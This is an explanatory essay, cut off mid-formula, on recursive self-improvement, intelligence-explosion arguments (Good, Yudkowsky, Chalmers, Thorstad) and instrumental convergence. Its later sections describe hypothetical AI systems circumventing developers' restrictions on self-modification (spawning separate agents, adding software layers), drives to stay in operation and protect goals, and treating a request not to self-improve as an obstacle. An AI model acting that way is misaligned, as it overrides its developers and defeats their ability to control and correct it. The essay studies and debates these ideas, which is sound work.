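# Would the first human-level AI improve itself? Recursive self-improvement, with or without friendly goals

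## What is recursive self-improvement, and where does the idea come from?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same, with or without human help. The successor may be a changed version of the same program or an entirely new system. Most of the interest in RSI comes from the possibility that it might lead to an "intelligence explosion", an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also think that an AI able to improve itself would do so whether or not its goals were good for humanity, though a person can accept either claim without the other. The claim about an intelligence explosion dates from 1965, and the claim about goals, in roughly its present form, dates from 2001.

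### From Good's machine to seed AI

Computer scientists have wanted software that improves itself since their field began, according to Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the idea famous. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Most later writing starts from this passage, including the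 *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

Quotations from Good often leave out some of what he wrote. His sentence about the last invention applies only if the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom restores in a book extract on Bookmate, an e-book service. Docility affects whether people come out of the process well, but not whether one machine can design the next, so Good had already separated the explosion from the problem of controlling it. He was also hopeful, and thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His paper describes machines designing other machines, the first of them probably made of "vast artificial neural circuitry", more than a single mind rewriting itself.

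Good's definition sets a very high bar. A human-level AI, meaning one that does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do, falls well short of it. MIRI's version of the argument requires only a machine that surpasses human skill at designing AIs. With this lower bar, self-improvement could start sooner, but the argument's proponents have more to prove.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, modelled the loop in 1985 with differential equations in which AI labour speeds up the growth of computing power (Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the idea in 1993 as the "singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to forecast by the old rules.

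Much of the current vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". It has full access to its own source code. At the infant stage it might only change bits of that code blindly, but at maturity it could rewrite any part of itself. Nobody is sure where the phrase "recursive self-improvement" first appeared. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Yudkowsky with popularising it and think it plausible that he coined it. The 2001 text uses both that phrase and "recursive self-enhancement".

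A second text, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, circulated in 2002 and was published in 2007. In it, Yudkowsky explained what he thought was new about a seed AI. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Evolution worked on the genes of early humans, and human brains then worked on a growing stock of knowledge. In both cases, advances in the material made further advances easier, while the improver's intelligence stayed roughly the same. He called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, advances in the material directly increase the improver's intelligence.

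"Strong" here does not mean fast. A seed AI would start out with very little intelligence, and Yudkowsky warned that nobody could infer even exponential growth in the early stages from the record of human culture. He expected human programmers to dominate at first, and set out stages by which the balance would shift:

- The AI does about as much as an optimising compiler, a tool that makes a program run faster without changing its design.
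- It improves a handful of its own components, too few to speed up the project.
- It takes over a significant part of the work, but the creativity of the programmers still drives overall progress.
- It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who remain better at it.

Parity and then AI leadership would come after these. He thought the AI might at some point along the way reach open-ended self-improvement, where each round of gains is enough to make the next round possible without any programmers. He admitted he had no idea where that point was. He called RSI "not a cheap way to achieve AI", since a system needs considerable intelligence before the feedback has much effect.

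### What "friendly" means

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals and conduct are good for humanity. "Friendliness", as he uses the word, means "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. It doesn't imply warmth or a copy of human social instincts. Yudkowsky roughly summarized the aim as eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In his working model, which gave most weight to individual choice, a friendly AI does nothing to people against their will and tries to fulfil their requests.

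He thought settling this content was the smaller part of the job, and that the distinctive problem was building a system that wants to learn what friendliness requires and keeps wanting to as it changes. A later overview from MIRI makes this condition part of the definition, describing Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations "that are reliably stable under self-improvement", so a system that is safe before it rewrites itself must still be safe afterward.

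*Creating Friendly AI* separates friendliness from the tendency to self-improve most clearly in a passage on "convergent subgoals". A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another. (Yudkowsky calls them "supergoals" and "subgoals".) Yudkowsky argued that some instrumental goals, including self-enhancement, serve so many different final goals that they "will pop up even if not designed". A friendly AI would have reason to improve itself because a more capable system can do more good, and an AI with some other goal would have reason to because greater capability would help it reach that goal. On this view, whether an AI is friendly has little bearing on whether it would try to become more capable.

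The 2001 text includes qualifications that later summaries often omit. Yudkowsky held that convergence across "generic" goals does not extend to every goal. A system whose goal is one finished, irreversible result has no further use for its own existence once it achieves that result, and a system whose goal is to shut itself down will not try to survive. MIRI's FAQ makes a stronger claim, descended from Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligent AI will "want" (MIRI's quotation marks) to self-improve whatever its goals are.

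Two other passages treat friendliness and self-improvement as separable in practice. In the first, which compares rival projects, Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a project that ignored it would not be much faster. He made an exception for a world with a huge surplus of computing power, where developers could breed AIs by simulated evolution and friendliness would take most of the effort. He based these predictions on his own theory and had no systems to test them on. The second passage assumes that an AI's improvement could take off before its friendliness is complete, and describes safeguards for that case, such as a mechanism that saves the program and halts it if progress suddenly accelerates.

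### How developers build an AI system today

Yudkowsky's early texts concern programs whose intelligence would lie largely in code that someone had designed. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose abilities lie in their weights, very long lists of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers write a comparatively short program to set the weights, rather than writing them by hand. The program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring how badly the network predicts what comes next and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. In a further phase, the network attempts tasks, for instance in programming or mathematics, and the program reinforces whatever led to good results. Both phases are called training. Afterwards, the developers run the model by sending it requests and collecting its answers,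 normally with the weights fixed.

A laboratory has to divide its computing power, which the field calls compute, between training the next model, running the current one and testing ideas. Researchers rarely know in advance which change to a training method will help, so they try ideas in small training runs before they commit to a large one.

The ideas under test mostly concern algorithms in a broad sense, such as the layout of the network or the rule for adjusting the weights. Economists track progress in these as algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so *A* doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple yardstick, the predictive accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, *A* rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine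 months. They note that a fuller account would also include performance on practical tasks and how gains depend on scale.

In their model, algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data together determine how capable an AI is. Human researchers raise algorithmic efficiency with the help of experiments and, increasingly, AI models. This creates a feedback loop, since better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps to find better algorithms. Ord gives small examples from the past decade, including AI that found better rules for adjusting weights and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

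### A program that edits itself, and a laboratory

*Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code "without human intervention". In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) writes that to start, such a program must have a model of itself, be able to read its own code and write new code, and conclude that its final goal calls for self-improvement. Turchin considers this last step the most important and least predictable.

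When a laboratory uses its current model to help build the next one, its staff know how they built the model, have the code and decide that a successor is worth having. The model doesn't need to do any of this itself. It may contribute by writing software or proposing experiments, as it would for any other user.

Access to its own source code would give a present-day model only limited help, because its abilities lie in weights that nobody can read and edit as a programmer edits a program. To get a substantially better model, a laboratory usually has to change its methods and train again, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The generation time is the time it takes to get from one system to its working successor. Yudkowsky asked designers of friendly AI to plan for a self-modifying system that reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. He compared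 this to planning a bridge for far heavier traffic than anyone expects, though he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

The two pictures partly overlap. A model can rewrite the software around it, such as its standing instructions and the tools it uses, in minutes and without retraining. Yudkowsky's 2002 stages also describe a laboratory fairly well. A laboratory where models write much of the code while people choose what to try is in his third stage, in which AI does a significant share of the work but human creativity still determines how fast it goes.

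### What counts as RSI

People use the term loosely, and Cunningham and colleagues find at least three senses. In the widest, RSI is any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first stone tools. In a narrow sense, which they trace to a 2026 paper by Favaro and Clark, the technology must have fully automated its own improvement. Others emphasize feedback and acceleration, with or without full automation.

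Ord deliberately uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. It covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds a new system, whether people do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or die out. This breadth suits an inquiry into whether the loop would accelerate, because a definition that included acceleration would assume the answer. The more specific possibilities then need their own names.

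| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Whether the gains grow or shrink with each round |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether anyone hands the work over |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips | How long the speeding-up lasts |
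| Intelligence explosion | AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less | Where it stops |
| Singular growth | In a mathematical model, growth reaches infinity at a finite date | How far reality follows the model |

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the case in the last row. Few others define the term so strictly, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so it is clearer to distinguish an intelligence explosion from growth to infinity.

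Under the inclusive definition, RSI is already under way. The more important questions are how much of the research AI does and whether that speeds up progress. Good treated these as one question when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines designing better machines. But machines could take over all AI research without setting off an explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

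## Why would a human-level AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Good made his case in three sentences. Spelled out, and with the bar lowered from an ultraintelligent machine to a human-level AI, it has four premises:

1. People build a human-level AI.
2. Designing AI is among the things it can do.
3. It does this work faster or more cheaply than its makers.
4. Each improvement raises its power to make the next one by enough to keep the process going.

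If all four hold, the AI builds a better successor, the successor builds a better one, and advances that would have taken human researchers years might arrive in months.

Good passed over the fourth premise when he wrote "unquestionably". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes a series in which one generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one and the series never ends, yet no machine is more than about 21% better than the people who started it. If each generation gains a steady 10% instead, the 49th is over a hundred times better than they are. Good's observation about better machines is true in both cases, so we need something more to tell which one to expect.

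### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted to identify exactly what an opponent of the argument would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. His timing is cautious. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

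He has two arguments for the first step. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second step depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, past a certain point, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. This step looks better supported now than it did in 2010, because the leading systems all come from machine learning and developers have extended it many times.

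Chalmers argues for the third step by induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers, so it can design something more intelligent than they could, and the same goes for whatever it designs. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, a more exact form of premise 4, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

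Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He distinguishes defeaters from structural obstacles, where that capacity doesn't grow as the argument requires, and from correlation obstacles, where it grows but other capacities grow little with it.

| Obstacle | How it would stop the process | Chalmers's answer |
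|---|---|---|
| Limits of intelligence (structural) | Humans are already near the highest possible level | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the ceiling |
| Failure of takeoff (structural) | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | People can program, and can improve on what they program |
| Diminishing returns (structural) | Each gain produces a smaller one | This is the most serious structural obstacle, but small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed |
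| Weak correlation | The ability that grows, such as programming, brings few others with it | A system with great design ability could build systems that have the other abilities |
| Situational defeaters | War, disaster or a shortage of resources intervenes | Nobody can exclude a disaster, but energy should last for many generations of AI+ |
| Motivational defeaters | People or AIs do not want a successor, or prevent one | These are the likeliest defeaters, though it is far from obvious that they will arise |

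The qualification "absent defeaters" weakens Chalmers's conclusion more than it might seem. He admits that the line between a defeater and a missing capacity is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either. For example, a laboratory might have plenty of capable AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. If that shortage is a defeater, it doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion, but the conclusion no longer implies an explosion in that laboratory.

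### Why self-rewriting might differ from human learning

People have already improved their own thinking by inventing writing, mathematics and the scientific method. Each helped with later inventions, but none of this produced an explosion on the scale that Good had in mind. Proponents therefore have to explain why an AI would be different.

Yudkowsky gave his explanation in 2008, building on his earlier distinction between an improver and the material it works on. He treats both evolution and human thought as optimisation processes, meaning processes that hit small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Evolution produced the cat, an extremely improbable arrangement of atoms, but the cat doesn't change how evolution works. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as sexual recombination, and points out that biologists divide the history of life around such events.

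Yudkowsky also argued that human culture has done little to change the brain. The inventor of Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rebuild his own brain to follow it. An AI that understood its own design could build such an insight into the machinery that produces its next insight. Yudkowsky concluded that the past growth of economies and technologies is a poor guide to what such an AI would do, because the human brains behind that growth stayed almost the same throughout.

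He also considered the worry that each equal gain might take exponentially more rewriting than the last. He replied that evolution exerted roughly constant pressure on the line that led to humans and didn't need exponentially more time for each step. He conceded that this was reasoning by analogy. The argument also relies on a single lineage, which people ask about because it happened to produce intelligence.

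Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that people already use tools to think. A good computer helps a chip designer design better chips, which go into the next computer, so improvements have been feeding back into the improver for decades at least. That seems right, and it makes the difference Yudkowsky described closer to one of degree than of kind. Chan, Winter and colleagues frame it this way in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). (Most of the paper's 22 authors work at universities and research institutes, and a few at AI companies.) They accept that earlier technologies had feedback loops, but the share of the work that AI takes over may be new. As that share rises, each advance in software speeds up more of the process that leads to the next.

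Their version also fits today's laboratories better. When a laboratory trains a new model and puts it to work on research, it has replaced the system that makes the improvements, whether or not anybody understands the weights. Human researchers don't change in this way between generations of chips.

### A workforce of millions

The third premise is about speed and cost, and Chan and colleagues make a rough estimate of what it could amount to. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimate divides the number of tokens that one company could generate in a day by the number that correspond to a day of one researcher's work:

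10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) ≈ 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The first figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate of how many tokens OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate. The second comes from a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average, in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Chan and colleagues estimate a workforce of between 2 million and 200 million, allowing for a roughly tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

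The estimate explicitly assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assigns every token OpenAI could generate to research, which would leave none for customers. And it counts the tokens from an eight-hour run as a day of expert work, although an AI working at expert level might need to generate far more. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, but the estimate leaves a very wide margin for error. If expert-level work took a hundred times as many tokens, and the company gave it only a tenth of its capacity, the result would still be equivalent to 20,000 researchers.

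Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, though. Many would duplicate each other's work, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and the researchers would all share the same chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that extra labour matters because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is good evidence that laboratories need the researchers they have, but weaker evidence about what ten times as many would achieve, because a laboratory that is short of people now could be short of chips once it has more people.

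The paper also describes how the workforce could grow once AI does all of the research. Depending on the task, the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers in eight months to a little over two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software alone would take longer. This begins a case for premise 4, because it identifies a way that the results of research could enlarge the research workforce.

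### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Millions of fast researchers might amount to more work rather than more intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of what Chalmers wrote but thinks speed and intelligence need to be distinguished more carefully. He imagines a simulated society running on a computer. If the computer speeds up everything in the simulation equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders see events race past until they can no longer follow them. Speed has exploded, but neither group has seen anyone become more intelligent.

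Speeding up only the agent, and not its surroundings, gives it longer to think about each observation. Its decisions should improve, but it also gets less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Adding more agents doesn't make any one of them cleverer. Hutter also sees no clear positive link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is, although an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant.

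Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which could happen without any rise in intelligence. It happens if computers double in speed with every two years of work and the workers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. He thinks the two explosions would reinforce each other, and that if intelligence met diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still have some of the same effects.

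Speed alone gives a proponent most of what the four-premise argument needs. Premise 3 requires the AI to do research faster or more cheaply, not to have deeper thoughts than any human. An AI no smarter than a good researcher, but a hundred times faster, would do a year's thinking in under four days. It would then have to wait for its experiments, much like Hutter's starved agent. To that extent, his point about speed becomes a point about experiments as a bottleneck.

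Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated world with fixed computing power, even with better algorithms. This bears directly on a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. He offers little argument for the claim, and algorithms have since improved a great deal. But laboratories were also buying far more chips over that period, so this progress doesn't show what algorithms can do without more chips.

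The AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea that a mind could improve itself in isolation. He holds that intelligence depends on its circumstances and that research is collective. A gifted person without books, colleagues or instruments would discover very little, so giving a machine a better "brain" might achieve little unless its circumstances improved too. Modern AI is also the accumulated work of thousands of people, and a machine only as able as one researcher would have to improve on it.

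The workforce estimate partly addresses this. If a company can run one AI researcher, it can probably run many, and they would start with much of humanity's written knowledge and the laboratory's own code. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) even gives the collective nature of research as his best reason to believe in open-ended self-improvement. Individuals forget, age and become set in their ways, but he sees no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn in the long run. He argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates a scientific community. He accepts that this makes the process slower, since it cannot begin with a single machine.

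Hall's own account suggests that Chollet's objection still has some force. Every learner has biases that help with some problems and mislead it on others. A community can overcome this limitation because its members have different biases, and sooner or later someone has biases that suit the problem. Twenty million copies of one model would presumably share most of their biases. They might resemble a single researcher with an enormous amount of time more than a scientific community, unless the laboratory found a way to make them differ.

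### Is there evidence for the growth?

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 papers about his argument and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad (2024) concentrates on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

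Thorstad argues against a strong hypothesis, that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most proponents have in mind. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

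Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. An AI might have more knowledge than any human researcher, but in Thorstad's view this would not help much, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. Even a mild decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits tend to slow any rapid growth.

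Thorstad finds that proponents offer little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers gives one example, the difference between Alan Turing and an average human, which was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad points out that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

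In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sets the rate of improvement equal to "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. To justify the falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled systems' capacity every 18 months, through software advances combined with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law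 going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising.

Thorstad is right that these two arguments do not establish premise 4, but his own evidence may not refute it. Chips kept improving at the same rate because researchers put in eighteen times as much effort, and in a self-improving system the AI itself would supply the extra effort. The outcome depends on whether the AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder, which people can try to measure. Chan and colleagues think the limited data favour acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty.

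His case is also much stronger against AI++, meaning machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, than against an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of AI progress compressed into months. If AI progress ran ten times faster for two years and then slowed down, it would count as an intelligence explosion but might still end far short of AI++. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

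### Measuring intelligence as one quantity

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips also went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would claim.

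But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether the extra computing power produced linear or exponential progress depends on whether skill means the rating or the odds, and we can't tell from the games which measure is right.

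Chalmers noticed that this is a problem for his own argument too. If the argument works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. Hutter gives an example in which rescaling creates an explosion. Like MIRI, he defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His formal version gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. No explosion is possible on this scale because scores have a ceiling, but if someone replaces each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), the scores of the same improving agents head towards infinity.

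This leaves the argument open to the complaint that its subject is unclear. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote about one of Chalmers's talks on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, and objected that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and it gives no unit for measuring differences in intelligence.

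Chalmers avoids this problem by reasoning about a particular ability, such as programming, instead of intelligence. Let *G* be a system's level of that ability, and let *G*′ be the highest level in any system it could create. Suppose that people can build a system whose level is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. Suppose also that whenever one system exceeds another in *G*, it exceeds it by at least the same ratio in *G*′. The first machine can then build a second with at least δ times its own level, and so on, so after *n* generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human level. The second supposition is the proportionality thesis applied to an ability that people might be able to test.

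Other abilities grow too if a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in them, which has to be shown for each ability. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he doubts that wisdom would grow as readily as the ability to calculate. An explosion in programming ability might leave some of the things people care about largely unchanged.

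Economists who model the loop do something similar when they measure progress by algorithmic efficiency. This measure has a great advantage over intelligence because it has a unit, but some of the difficulty remains. Some advances let a system do what earlier systems could with less compute, while others let it do what no earlier system could. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a single measure should weigh one against the other.

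### Is "human level" the right threshold?

Chalmers defines AI by the intelligence of the average human, who cannot design an AI. A machine at that level might therefore satisfy premise 1 but not premise 2. Defining human-level AI to include skill at AI research avoids this problem, but premise 1 then predicts a much more capable machine and is harder to defend.

Hall argued in 2007 that having a certain level of intelligence doesn't guarantee the ability to reproduce it. Chimpanzees are intelligent, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would set off an intelligence explosion. He concluded that it would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He expected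 this to come late, and thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. They note that the work is mostly digital, that much of it has clear measures of success, and that the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. They add that the first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its competitors. An AI could therefore be good enough at AI research to start a loop of self-improvement while it was still worse than people at many other jobs. Chalmers similarly noted that the process need not start at the human level. In principle, a system well below that level could start it if it could design better systems, though he wasn't sure that any such system was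 possible.

Unevenness can also delay the loop, because AI research requires many different skills. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have found better solutions to a research problem in AI safety than human experts did. Yet GPT-6, an OpenAI model from 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. A system may be far above the human level at most of the work and still depend on people for the rest, so the research can go only as fast as those people do their part.

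A more useful threshold would be the point at which a laboratory progresses so much faster with its AI systems than without them that progress keeps accelerating on its own. AI systems could reach that point without matching people at every part of research. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automated AI research had not yet reached it, but that the gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

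## Would an AI improve itself whatever its goals?

An AI that could design a better successor might not want to. Chalmers thought that a failure of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. The standard reply is that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to improve itself. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Yudkowsky made the argument in 2001, but most of the later debate goes back to two papers, one by Steve Omohundro and one by Nick Bostrom.

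### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve oneself, protect one's goals, stay in operation and acquire resources.

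In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot takes whatever actions seem most likely to serve that goal. Once it is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware, because a more efficient algorithm helps it in every future game, not just the current one. The argument does not depend on chess, so a robot whose goal was to cure malaria would have the same reason to improve itself.

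Omohundro also thought that developers would struggle to prevent this. If they blocked access to the robot's code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it might build separate agents to run the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software over the old one and change that instead. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. The comparison gives his argument little support, since many people have goals and spend nothing on improving themselves.

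His workarounds also depend on the aversion being narrow. An AI averse only to editing a particular file has reason to look for another route to self-improvement. But if an AI gives real weight to its developers' wish that it not become more capable, every route goes against that wish.

### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept Omohundro's basic idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of goals do it, because it saves them trouble that would get in the way of those goals. Bostrom expected many types of intelligent agent to seek self-improvement, which he calls cognitive enhancement, because greater intelligence tends to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make it more likely to achieve its final goals.

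Bostrom wrote "many" because he saw exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Enhancement also takes time and effort, and the gains may not justify them. Some agents might have goals that involve not knowing certain things. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

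Omohundro and Bostrom also differ on how far an agent would go to make itself rational. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove every inconsistency it had the resources to remove. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could spend everything they have driving in circles. Bostrom discussed inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit in a similar way. He saw no general reason to remove them all, since an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker loses little by keeping them.

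Bostrom's strongest claim applies only to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the whole future. He argued that such an agent would place a very high value on enhancing itself. The first human-level AI might not be in that position, because it could have many copies, several close rivals and developers watching it.

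### Why intelligence and goals have to be independent

Bostrom begins with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as it is for medicine. He starts with this thesis because if intelligence always brought good goals with it, every AI clever enough to redesign itself would be friendly, and nobody would need to ask what an unfriendly one would do.

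Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could fail to discover what is morally right, even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. It might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty people need to understand such facts. He allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complex goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

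The thesis is about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not how often each will occur. Bostrom himself points out that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice.

Yudkowsky argued that the case for self-improvement applies to a friendly AI as much as to any other. But a friendly AI may also have better reasons not to improve itself. His friendly AI does nothing to people against their will, so if its developers have asked it not to modify itself, it has a strong reason not to. An AI that cares only about paperclips would treat the request as an obstacle at most.

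### When does improvement pay?

Suppose that an agent has 100 units of effort, and that each unit, used directly, yields one unit of whatever the agent wants. It could instead spend 20 units on improving itself and use the other 80 afterwards. If the improvement makes it 1.5 times as able, those 80 units yield 120, so it should improve itself. If the gain is only 1.2-fold, they yield 96, and it should get on with the work. In general, an agent with *E* units of effort that can spend *c* of them to multiply its ability by *m* does better by improving itself when

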